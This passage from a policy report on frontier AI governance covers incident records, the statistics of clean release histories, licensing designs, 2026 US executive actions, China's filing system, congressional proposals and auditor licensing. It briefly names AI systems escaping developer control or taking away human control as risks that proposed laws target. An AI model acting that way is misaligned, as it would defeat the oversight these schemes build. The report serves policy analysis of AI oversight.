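| System cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and tests | Mostly reported by the company, with some findings by outside testers | Models at the time of release | Different tests at each company, and less about internal models |
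| Audit reports | Found by others | Whether a company follows its framework | Few exist, and Illinois's audit law starts only in January 2027 |
| Court and agency decisions | Mostly proved | Violations that an authority chose to pursue | Few and slow, and settlements may leave the facts open |
| Public incident databases | Mostly reported by the press or the public | Harm that outsiders can see | Few internal incidents, and more attention to famous companies |

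The best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the OECD's incident monitor. Both rely heavily on news coverage, so they are good at capturing events such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim was another company. They may never include a case where a model misbehaved in a laboratory and harmed nobody.

Raw counts from these databases can also mislead. Suppose ten incidents involve a chatbot with 500 million users and one involves a chatbot with 50,000. The first has 0.02 incidents per million users and the second has 20, a rate a thousand times higher. A single incident is too little to establish that rate reliably, but officials still need to know how many people use each product before they compare companies.

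Old safety frameworks matter because companies can change their promises. Suppose Northmere promised in its 2025 framework to stop training any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but in its 2026 version promised only to consult the board. If it made the change before any test gave a worrying result, it weakened its promise without breaking it. But if Northmere kept training a model that had failed the test while the old text still applied, it broke its promise. An official needs both texts, their dates and the test results to tell which happened. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have a federal regulator put every framework in a public catalogue. The catalogue would be more useful if it also kept replaced versions.

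In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises dating from 2023. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But the researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose this could score zero. The results are therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises.

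ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* is harsher. It claims that the top three developers have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises since about 2024. ARI doesn't list the cases, and it campaigns for binding federal standards. An official shouldn't enter the claim in a company's record without finding the promise, the date and the conduct behind it.

Even a well-documented case can be hard to classify. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 but published its safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking a pledge from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, while the company described the March version as experimental. An official could easily confirm the dates but would still have to decide whether the pledge covered experimental releases.

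### What a clean record can prove

Suppose Northmere has released twelve models and officials know of no serious incident involving any of them. If each release independently has the same chance *p* of leading to an incident, the chance of twelve releases without one is (1 − *p*)^12. At 95% confidence, statisticians rule out any *p* that would make this result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^12 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%, so they rule out any chance higher than that.

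Northmere's record is therefore compatible with an incident rate of up to about 22% per release. The true rate may be much lower, even close to zero, but a company with a true rate of 10% would have a 28% chance of twelve clean releases.

The upper bound on *p* rises if some incidents stay hidden. If officials learn of only half of them, the chance that a release produces a known incident is *p*/2. That chance can be as high as 22%, so *p* can be as high as about 44%. If officials learn of fewer than about 22% of incidents, twelve clean releases don't rule out any value of *p*, because even a company that had an incident at every release would have more than a 5% chance of appearing clean.

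These figures assume that each release has either one incident or none, that every incident has the same chance of reaching officials, and that every model has been in use long enough for problems to appear. A model released last week, for example, has hardly had time to fail. If all twelve models use the same safety filter, they may share an undiscovered weakness, so they provide less evidence than twelve independent products would. And if the thirteenth model is far more capable than the others, its risk may be higher than any of theirs.

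To lower the upper bound to 5%, Northmere would need 59 clean releases with full reporting, or 119 if half of incidents went unreported. A 1% bound would take 299 clean releases even with full reporting, or about 50 years at six releases a year. Officials can't wait that long to learn whether a company is likely to cause a catastrophe. They would learn more from events that happen more often, such as near misses, failed safety tests and faults that auditors find, although these show only indirectly how likely a disaster is.

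### Is it fair to judge a developer by its past?

Developers that report honestly can look worse than those that don't. Suppose Northmere has 10 incidents and reports 9, while a rival of the same size has 20 and reports 5. The rival would look safer to anyone who only counted reports. Officials can partly correct for this by checking how many of the incidents they learned about from someone else, such as a hospital or an employee, the company had also reported. If Northmere had reported 9 out of 10 of these and the rival 2 out of 8, the rival's short list would be suspicious. The estimate would be rough, because incidents that other people notice are also harder for a company to hide.

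The law can also make it less risky for developers to be honest. Under ARI's proposal, a developer would not be penalized just for making a truthful disclosure, and it would be protected if it corrected its own filing errors in good faith. An authority could still punish the conduct that caused an incident. These protections would work best alongside real penalties for hiding incidents, since American hospitals faced little risk if they stayed silent.

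A new developer with no releases has no incidents, but the calculation above would put the upper bound on its incident rate at 100%, so officials should record its history as unknown instead of clean. They can still look at its founders' proved conduct at earlier companies, the record of any business it took over, and how it handled testing before its first release. They shouldn't treat a short history as a fault, because that would protect established developers from competitors who may be more careful.

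Officials could let technical faults lose weight quickly and keep concealment at full weight for as long as the same managers remain in charge. Some developers may argue that old conduct predicts little when models change every few months. That is a good argument about technical faults, but it is less convincing about how a company is run. If Northmere withdrew a model in 2025 because it gave dangerous medical advice, the failure may be weak evidence about a 2027 model with different training and safeguards. On company conduct, Egan and colleagues found that differences in misconduct between financial firms persisted over time, and that advisers were more than twice as likely to commit misconduct at firms whose executives had records of it. AI companies may differ from brokerages, but a company that hid an incident involving one model could do the same with a later model.

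Companies also need a way to correct mistakes in their records. Suppose a public database attributes an incorrect drug dose to Northmere when it came from Tarnbrook's hospital tool. Northmere should be able to see the entry in its official record and send evidence against it. Before changing anything, officials should also ask the hospital and Tarnbrook, because, as the brokers' requests showed, a company can easily win a correction that nobody has a reason to oppose. If the evidence supports Northmere, the public page should show the correction within days. The authority should keep the original entry beside the correction in its file, so that officials would notice if Northmere later disputed a dozen more.

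## Granting, limiting and withdrawing a licence

A company's track record matters most when an authority can refuse it a licence because of that record. New York only registers developers, so it can't do this. If the state licensed them, officials who found that Northmere had hidden an incident could refuse its next application, or approve it on condition that an inspector watched every safety test. Those decisions could stop a business worth billions from selling its main product, so the law would have to set out how officials make them.

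### The choices in a licensing decision

A legislature can require permission before training, before release, or at both points. It could also add a check during training, which can take several months. Anderljung and colleagues note that companies commonly save a copy of a model partway through to check its progress. An authority could make Northmere test that copy for dangerous abilities before continuing training.

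The legislature must also decide whether to license the company or the model. A company licence suits questions about management, such as whether Northmere guards its model weights properly, and it can cover models that Northmere never sells. A model licence suits questions that a test can answer. Aviation regulators use both, certifying each airline to operate and approving each type of aircraft separately.

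A scheme for licensing companies needs a sensible rule about who must hold a licence. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licensing only "dominant" online platforms, judged by their users and sales. Guha and colleagues point out that a rule like that could have missed OpenAI, which was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

The criteria should base what the company may do on what testers find. Anderljung and colleagues outline four outcomes. If a severe risk is extremely unlikely, the model needs no special limits. If testers find no severe risk but remain unsure, the developer monitors the released model closely for perhaps 12 months and keeps its weights away from high-risk parties. If a model can help design vaccines but could also help someone make a germ that evades them, the developer may release it with safeguards, such as checking customers' identities.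 If safeguards can't control a severe risk, the developer should keep the model off the market and consider deleting it.

Suppose Northmere's model can help people make both vaccines and dangerous germs. The authority might license it for two years, on condition that Northmere sells it only to laboratories whose identity it has checked and reports attempted misuse every month. The time limit means that Northmere must show at renewal that the model still meets the standard, whereas officials who want to withdraw the licence before then must show that something has gone wrong.

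Officials also need to be able to suspend a licence quickly while they investigate. A full suspension can do harm if hospitals depend on the model, so the authority should also be able to suspend a single function or stop new sales. Neither suspension nor withdrawal works well on an open model, because once a developer has published the weights, thousands of people may hold copies that cancelling the licence won't delete. The decision to allow an open release is therefore close to final, which is a good reason to test such models more thoroughly beforehand.

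Northmere should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Keeping the model on sale during the appeal may leave a dangerous product available for months, but withdrawing it means a mistaken official can ruin a company before a judge hears the case. One compromise is an emergency suspension that lapses after 14 days unless a judge extends it.

### Why license development as well as release

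Anderljung and colleagues compare a release licence with the approval that a drug needs before sale, but give several reasons why such a licence may not be enough. Thieves can steal a model, or an employee can leak it, before its release. Developers use new models internally and let paid testers try them, which blurs the line between development and release. A company may also keep a model to itself and sell what the model helps it invent. An authority that oversees development also learns about new abilities sooner and can update its rules.

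The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports their case, because a release licence would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model involved.

The requirements that Anderljung and colleagues suggest for a development licence mostly concern the company. It would have to protect its models from theft, keep registers of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each training run. Inspectors can check all of these before the next model exists, when officials can't yet judge the model itself. A legislature could therefore license companies to develop models and license each model for release.

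The United States has precedents for controlling work at the development stage. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they test them, and must fly under restrictions. The Select Agent Program makes laboratories register, but it also inspects the premises and requires security checks on the people who handle dangerous germs, so it works more like a licence than the term "registration" suggests.

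A badly run development licence could do more damage than a badly run release licence because it could stop research, including research on making models safer. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that licensing might burden the developers of existing models out of proportion to the danger. They thought it justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches seemed inadequate, and wanted governments to help smaller developers with the cost of complying. In 2026 the American government restricted two models without a licensing law.

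### Licensing without a statute in the United States

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the White House began work on a review process. President Trump abruptly cancelled an early version of the order. Lawfare reports that one reason was a fear that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead.

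The president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It tells the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. It also gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the developer and the government would choose together.

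Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some people involved had wanted compulsory testing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). David Sacks, an influential adviser who was by then outside the White House, secured the voluntary design and the 30-day limit.

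Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | The president | Authority to direct federal agencies | An order to design a voluntary framework |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Export controls | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Trump administration | A request to OpenAI | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners |
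| 8 July | Trump administration | Informal clearance | OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 widely |
| Early August | White House and agencies | The June order | A finished but unpublished framework |

Commerce had told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Reddy reports in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that Anthropic couldn't reliably do so and therefore withdrew both models from everyone. Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign nationals. Under American export law, giving a foreign national controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, which helps explain how an export rule could affect users there. Mythos later returned for a small group of approved cyber defenders.

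In an announcement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said that it was beginning with a limited preview at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The centre, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and took the request as a threat. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have shared officials' worries about the model or wanted to keep their goodwill.

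The administration could in practice approve, limit and withdraw models, which are the main powers of a licensing authority. But applicants had no published criteria, decision deadline or appeal procedure, which a licensing law would normally provide. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also calls the result an involuntary licensing system in practice.

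The Center for American Progress says the June directive starkly contradicted the order signed ten days earlier, but the legal contradiction is less clear. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit would need an existing statute or a new law, and that courts would quickly block one without either. The administration could rely on an export control statute against Anthropic. It used no such statute against OpenAI, but a court had nothing to block as long as OpenAI agreed.

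The administration intervened mainly because it feared what hackers could do with the models. According to the order, burdensome regulation would also stifle American innovation, and officials should work with companies to strengthen the country's computer systems. That approach is faster, since Congress might take years to pass a licensing law. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

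The centre objects mainly to the secrecy and the president's sole control. It warns that an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one. It also notes that the Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", which makes it harder to know why Commerce acted. There is no proof that the directive was retaliation, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to test.

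Others criticised how officials worked. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban on foreign users chaotic. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system".

Reddy explains why a voluntary framework can become hard to refuse. A developer can learn whether the classified test covers its model only by taking part, and taking part also gives it a say in who gets early access. After what happened in June, Reddy thinks developers are unlikely to ignore the framework, even if nothing forces them to join.

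According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework has a large gap because it leaves out open models. A Washington consultant told Axios that voluntary cooperation was never going to be the right tool for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The government can therefore ask OpenAI to hold back a model while anyone can download a foreign one, though the two may not be equally dangerous.

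An official said in early August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it when Conner (2026) wrote about it on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, said it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could still share them with foreign governments.

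Lau and colleagues report that in November a business leaders' group called on Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California published recommendations on 18 November for safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers for the state. The federal bills on testing before release and on suspending models had not become law by late November, according to Tam's law-firm summary, *United States*.

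If Congress passes a licensing law, developers may challenge it under the First Amendment. Courts are likely to treat a published algorithm as protected speech, but are less likely to protect a model's weights. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled on a Maryland law that made cinemas submit films to a censor. It held that the censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and prove its case there. By analogy, Congress would find it easier to defend a release licence with published criteria, short deadlines and prompt judicial review than an open-ended power to refuse one. Congress would also have to grant the power explicitly, because the Supreme Court is reluctant to read such broad economic powers into vague language.

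### China's filing system

China has had something close to a national licence since 2023, which officials call filing. In July that year, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued interim measures for generative AI services jointly with six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning; the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security; and the broadcasting regulator. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

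A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing. In practice this includes most public chatbots. If Northmere wanted to launch a chatbot, it would first test it against a technical standard. The version published in February 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subverting state power to discrimination. At least 90% of the chatbot's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer.

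Northmere would then send its results and documents to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there can test the chatbot themselves and ask for changes before passing the file to the national office.

Services built on a model that has already been through this process can take a lighter route. If Tarnbrook's Chinese app only sent patients' questions to such a model and displayed the answers, it could register with the provincial office. If Tarnbrook fine-tuned the model first, it would probably need a full filing. The app must show users which filed model it relies on.

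The CAC publishes lists of the services that have completed each route. It counted 302 full filings by the end of 2024, including 238 from that year, or about 20 a month. Local offices had registered another 105 services by then. The number of full filings passed 600 in November 2025.

Chinese officials, unlike New York's registrar, examine the service itself, and the company has to wait for them to finish, so a filing works much like a licence. Officials can also delay an application by asking for another change, and a company that is never refused may have nothing to appeal.

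China's system shows that a government can process hundreds of AI services, which is relevant to the objection that licensing would overwhelm officials. But the tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, so they reveal little about whether a model could escape its developer's control. Many of them also protect the state from criticism, which shows why the Center for American Progress worries that an American president could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release.

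### Three American proposals

Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed more formal systems.

| Proposal | Who gives permission | What needs permission | How the government stops a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal's charter framework | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for others | Operating as an AI company, and releasing a high-risk system | Federal inspectors order a shutdown |
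| Sanders-Casar bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Developing or distributing certain advanced models, and deploying each one | The department orders changes, disconnection from the internet or a shutdown |
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody | Nothing | The Commerce Department asks a federal judge |

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, published her framework for chartering AI companies on 1 October but has not yet turned it into a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would need reapproval every ten years. Each board would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them,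 but not both.

Jayapal modelled her proposal on bank charters, which a federal agency grants, but Congress itself would approve the largest AI companies. Members could hardly examine each company as a bank examiner would, and companies would have a strong reason to fund members' campaigns. A single round of investment can also raise a company's valuation past $1 billion, which would move it from the new authority to Congress even if its models had not changed. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so nobody knows how many businesses would need a charter.

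Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, and it remains in committee. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a permanent ban on systems that could outperform people at most intellectual tasks, or that could destroy humanity or take away human control. The bill would also pause work on certain advanced models. A developer that broke the rules could lose its authorisation, and people who recklessly violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would give the proposed department far stronger powers than Commerce used in June, and would base them in statute. But prison terms could make engineers less willing to admit mistakes.

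Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, a developer could release a model without permission, and the government would have to justify stopping it. According to Baker Botts, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

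This would prevent two departments from issuing conflicting orders and give a company a hearing before it lost its product. It would also have prevented Commerce from acting against Anthropic by its own directive in June, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in the idea. The main weakness is that the government would need good evidence of a disaster that hasn't happened. The draft partly addresses this by requiring outside evaluators to report any imminent risk of such a disaster to Commerce within 72 hours. A judge might still take days to understand a technical dispute while the model remained in use.

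As a middle course, the Center for American Progress would have Congress let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This seems the best starting point for emergencies, because officials could act the same day but would soon have to defend the decision.

### When several authorities must agree

Suppose Northmere needs consent from the Commerce Department, the NSA and the health regulator, and each independently approves 90% of sound applications. All three would approve only about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so more than a quarter of sound applications would fail even though no authority is especially strict.

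Requiring several consents also stops more unsound applications. If each of three authorities wrongly approves 20% of them, all three will approve only 0.8%. The table compares this with other rules. For rules with a deadline, its figures are based on an 80% chance that each authority other than the lead decides within 60 days.

| Rule | Sound applications approved | Unsound applications approved |
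|---|---|---|
| One authority decides alone | 90% | 20% |
| All three must consent, with no deadline | 73% | 0.8% |
| Any two of the three must consent | 97% | 10% |
| All three must consent, and silence after 60 days means refusal | 37% | 0.4% |
| All three must consent, and silence after 60 days means consent | 78% | 4.7% |
| A lead authority must decide, and the other two have 60 days to veto | 76% | 2.6% |

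A lead authority that decides alone would approve most sound applications, but it would also approve 25 times as many unsound ones as the three authorities deciding together. It could make better decisions by considering the other two's advice. Letting the other two veto an application for 60 days reduces the number of unsound approvals but brings back most of the unjustified refusals.

Deadlines matter as much as the number of authorities. An understaffed authority that misses its deadline can block an application if silence counts as refusal, or let a dangerous model through if silence counts as consent. Silence shouldn't count as consent for a model that might help make a biological weapon. The lead authority could instead grant one extension and then take over the late authority's decision.

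The figures apply when the authorities judge independently. If they all relied on the same test report, fewer sound applications would fail, but a mistake in the report could lead all three to the wrong decision. Northmere could also reapply after a refusal. If the authorities decided afresh and independently each time, 93% of sound applications would succeed within two attempts, though applicants refused the first time would have to wait again.

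A legislature can avoid much of this by giving each authority power over only part of the decision. The health regulator could bar hospitals from using Northmere's model without stopping its sale to anyone else. The NSA could require stronger security but would have no say over medical advice. China's measures have seven signatories, but a company deals mainly with the CAC when it files and doesn't need seven separate approvals.

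### Standards, expertise and established companies

Guha and colleagues question whether officials could judge the applications at all. A crash test imitates the accidents that cars have, but a general-purpose model has no single use, so examiners can't foresee every use that needs testing. A model that is harmless as a translator may be dangerous when someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

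This objection is convincing against certifying a model as "safe", but weaker against testing for a few severe dangers. Officials can test whether a model can break into a protected computer network without knowing every way it might be used. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order, despite rejecting compulsory licensing, began to build the measuring tool that such licensing would need. But the NSA's test is classified, so outsiders can't tell how good it is.

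A test should also measure how much danger the model adds. Anderljung and colleagues agree that an ability is dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm. Guha and colleagues found that the pointers on pandemic germs that students got from chatbots in 2023 were similar to those on Wikipedia. That finding is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026, but licensing officials should repeat the comparison with current models.

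Developers update their models constantly, so a licensing authority must also decide when Northmere has to apply again. The US Food and Drug Administration has explored letting manufacturers agree some future changes to an AI medical device in advance, but not its use on a new group of patients. An AI licence could similarly allow bug fixes and stronger safety filters, but require a new application if Northmere gave the model internet access or trained it much further.

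Expertise is scarcer than Anderljung and colleagues hoped. The FDA had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, but it had been learning how since it approved the first in 1995. Its median review time for standard drug applications was still 10.1 months in 2018, and a frontier model could be out of date by the end of a review that long. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 only 12 days after its preview, but the public doesn't know what they checked.

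A new authority could gain experience before it had the power to refuse licences. Guha and colleagues suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under official supervision. Pilots in financial technology helped officials write better rules. To keep the industry from capturing its regulator, Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating staff between roles and making officials wait before they take jobs at the companies they supervised. These measures wouldn't increase the supply of experts, so a government would still have to compete with AI companies for staff.

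Licensing may also protect established companies. According to Guha and colleagues, the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $1.141 billion in one study, and few small firms can afford that. They also cite evidence that licensing sometimes improves the quality of health services, but that stricter requirements bring smaller and smaller improvements.

For frontier developers, delay may matter more than fees. A $20 million licence application would take half of the $40 million that Quillon, the investor-funded laboratory, earned in three years, but would equal only 0.5% of the $4 billion it spends each year. If a review held up its only new model for 90 days, Quillon would spend almost $1 billion in that time, although some of the money would fund useful work on the next model. Northmere could keep selling its older models during such a review.

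Secrecy adds to the advantage of established companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed its framework, while big companies had read it. A coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. Publishing it would take few resources and would let Quillon prepare for the same test as Northmere. A legislature could also set fixed review times and help smaller developers with testing costs, while holding every model to the same safety standard.

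## Licensing the outside auditors

A government that licensed Northmere would need its own experts to judge the company's models, and such experts are scarce. Several American laws and bills instead leave the developer unlicensed and register or license the private organisations that check it. Northmere could then release a model without permission or a prior audit, but most of these schemes would require it to open its files to an outside auditor at regular intervals.

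### Why regulate the auditor instead

A law that licenses auditors is easier to pass than one that licenses developers, because it gives no official the power to delay a product. It also answers a common complaint about voluntary safety promises. MLex (2026) reports that, after AI agents surprised the companies that built them, policymakers increasingly don't want those companies "grading themselves".

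Licensing outside auditors gives an authority access to staff it doesn't have to employ. A private auditor can offer salaries closer to those of AI companies than the authority can, and a single license covers its work at every developer that hires it. Sensitive files can also stay at the developer's offices.

An authority that relies on outside auditors loses direct knowledge of the developer. It reads only what the auditor noticed and chose to write down, and its own officials get little practice at examining models. It still needs some experts, because officials must be able to judge a test for biological weapons risk to judge an auditor's plan for running one. If the developer pays the auditor and can replace it, the auditor also has a reason to be lenient.

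### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed scheme. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives contains two separate checks, and very large developers such as Northmere would undergo both.

Every large developer would hire a third party each year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. This auditor would need relevant experience but no licence. Very large developers would also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. Suppose Northmere promises in its framework to test for biological weapons risk once a year, and does so. The annual auditor would report that Northmere had kept its promise, but the licensed organisation could report that one test a year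 is too few for a company that changes its models every month.

A firm that wants a licence as an outside auditor would send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them, and how it would keep up with new technology. It would also name its subcontractors and describe its staff's qualifications. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary, with advice from expert panels, would have to find that the firm was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

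To be "adequate", the plan must ensure that the models Corvane assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Corvane would therefore have to estimate the benefits too, such as the value of future medicines, and weigh them against a small chance of mass death. Engineers have no special skill at this, and two honest organisations could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

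The Under Secretary would write most of the independence rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Those rules would have to require licensed organisations to report their funding and audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill itself sets the rules for the annual audit. The auditor and the organisation it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

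At least every six months, Corvane would report to the Under Secretary and Northmere at the same time, so Northmere couldn't ask for a softer version first. Northmere would then have 14 days to tell Corvane how it would correct any problems, and Corvane would have seven days to give an opinion on whether those corrections were enough. If Corvane found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

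The Under Secretary would have to revoke Corvane's licence on finding that its plan was materially misleading, that its methods were obsolete, or that it had seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence or broken its other duties. The same would apply if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level, unless Corvane could show that it had reported the failure and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't act rather than because of a flaw in Corvane's own work.

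Suppose the auditor Corvane warns in March that users can get past Northmere's safety filter, and recommends limiting the model to customers whose identity Northmere has checked. Northmere ignores the advice, and in June a criminal gets past the filter. Corvane would probably keep its licence. If the criminal had instead stolen the model through a security system that Corvane had approved, the March warning wouldn't help Corvane keep its licence.

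The defence is fair because Corvane can't force Northmere to do anything, but it also gives Corvane a reason to list every weakness it can imagine. The requirement that each correction be adequate limits this a little, but the Under Secretary could also make organisations rank their warnings by urgency.

Compulsory revocation may work badly in a small market. If only two organisations had licences, revoking one would leave all the very large developers with the other, so officials might avoid finding an organisation at fault. A power to suspend a licence or bar an organisation from one kind of test would be easier to use. The duty also cannot begin until at least a year after the first organisation with room for a client gets a licence. If no organisation qualified, very large developers would have only the annual audit. The bill asks GAO to report every year on how many organisations have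 licences and how independent they are.

### Illinois, California and Anthropic's draft

Illinois requires audits but regulates the auditors lightly. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety. The developer hires the auditor, and the fee can't depend on the findings, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which was written before the governor signed the bill.

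Law firms disagree about how much the auditor must examine. Skadden says the audit covers compliance with the whole Act, while DLA Piper (2026) says it covers only the section on safety frameworks. On either reading, the audit is closer to the FRONTIER Act's annual check than to its licensed assessment. New York's legislature passed a similar duty in its RAISE Act but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

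California is regulating auditors before requiring frontier developers to hire any. The governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors at the state's Government Operations Agency. From 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They file their name, certifications, a 500-word description and their standard procedure. This is registration rather than licensing because the agency doesn't first judge whether an auditor is competent, although it can later remove one for breaking the rules.

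Under those rules, an auditor can't check its own work, or assign someone who in the past year worked for the company on the matter under audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while the audit is under way. A Corvane employee auditing Northmere could therefore ask it for a job as soon as the audit ended.

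The second law, SB 813, doesn't require companies to hire an auditor. By 2028 the same agency must write criteria for designating auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit carried out to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. That gives companies some reason to pay for one. BSA, a software trade group, called a state scheme premature even after legislators removed a planned safety commission from the bill.

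Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each covered developer, according to Baker Botts. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the outcome, CNA reports in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. CNA also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

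The developer chooses the auditor in almost every scheme.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who reads the report | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer | Developer | Developer, Commerce and attorneys general; redacted copy for the public | Developer, by hiring another; no licence to revoke |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer, under funding rules still to be written | Commerce and developer; redacted copy for the public | Commerce, by revoking the licence |
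| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer; summary for the public | Developer, by hiring another |
| California AB 1405 | Normally the company audited | Normally the company audited | The company audited | State agency, after notice and a chance to correct the fault; accountancy board for licensed accountants |
| California SB 813 | Any company that wants an audit | The company, at market rates | No general rule; yearly report on methods for the agency and legislature | State agency, by ending the designation |
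| Anthropic's draft | Developer, on the June framework's design | Developer | Commerce, within 72 hours, for imminent risks | No published procedure |

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report only to the company that bought it. If Corvane found that Northmere had broken state law, the agency that registered Corvane might never learn of it. Anthropic's June framework would instead have evaluators publish a review of the developer's own risk report and say whether they disagreed with it.

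Federal law could also displace much of this state regulation. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, which would probably end Illinois's requirement. California's register might survive because its duties fall on auditors. Anthropic's draft would also override state rules on third-party audits, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

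### The breast implants that passed every audit

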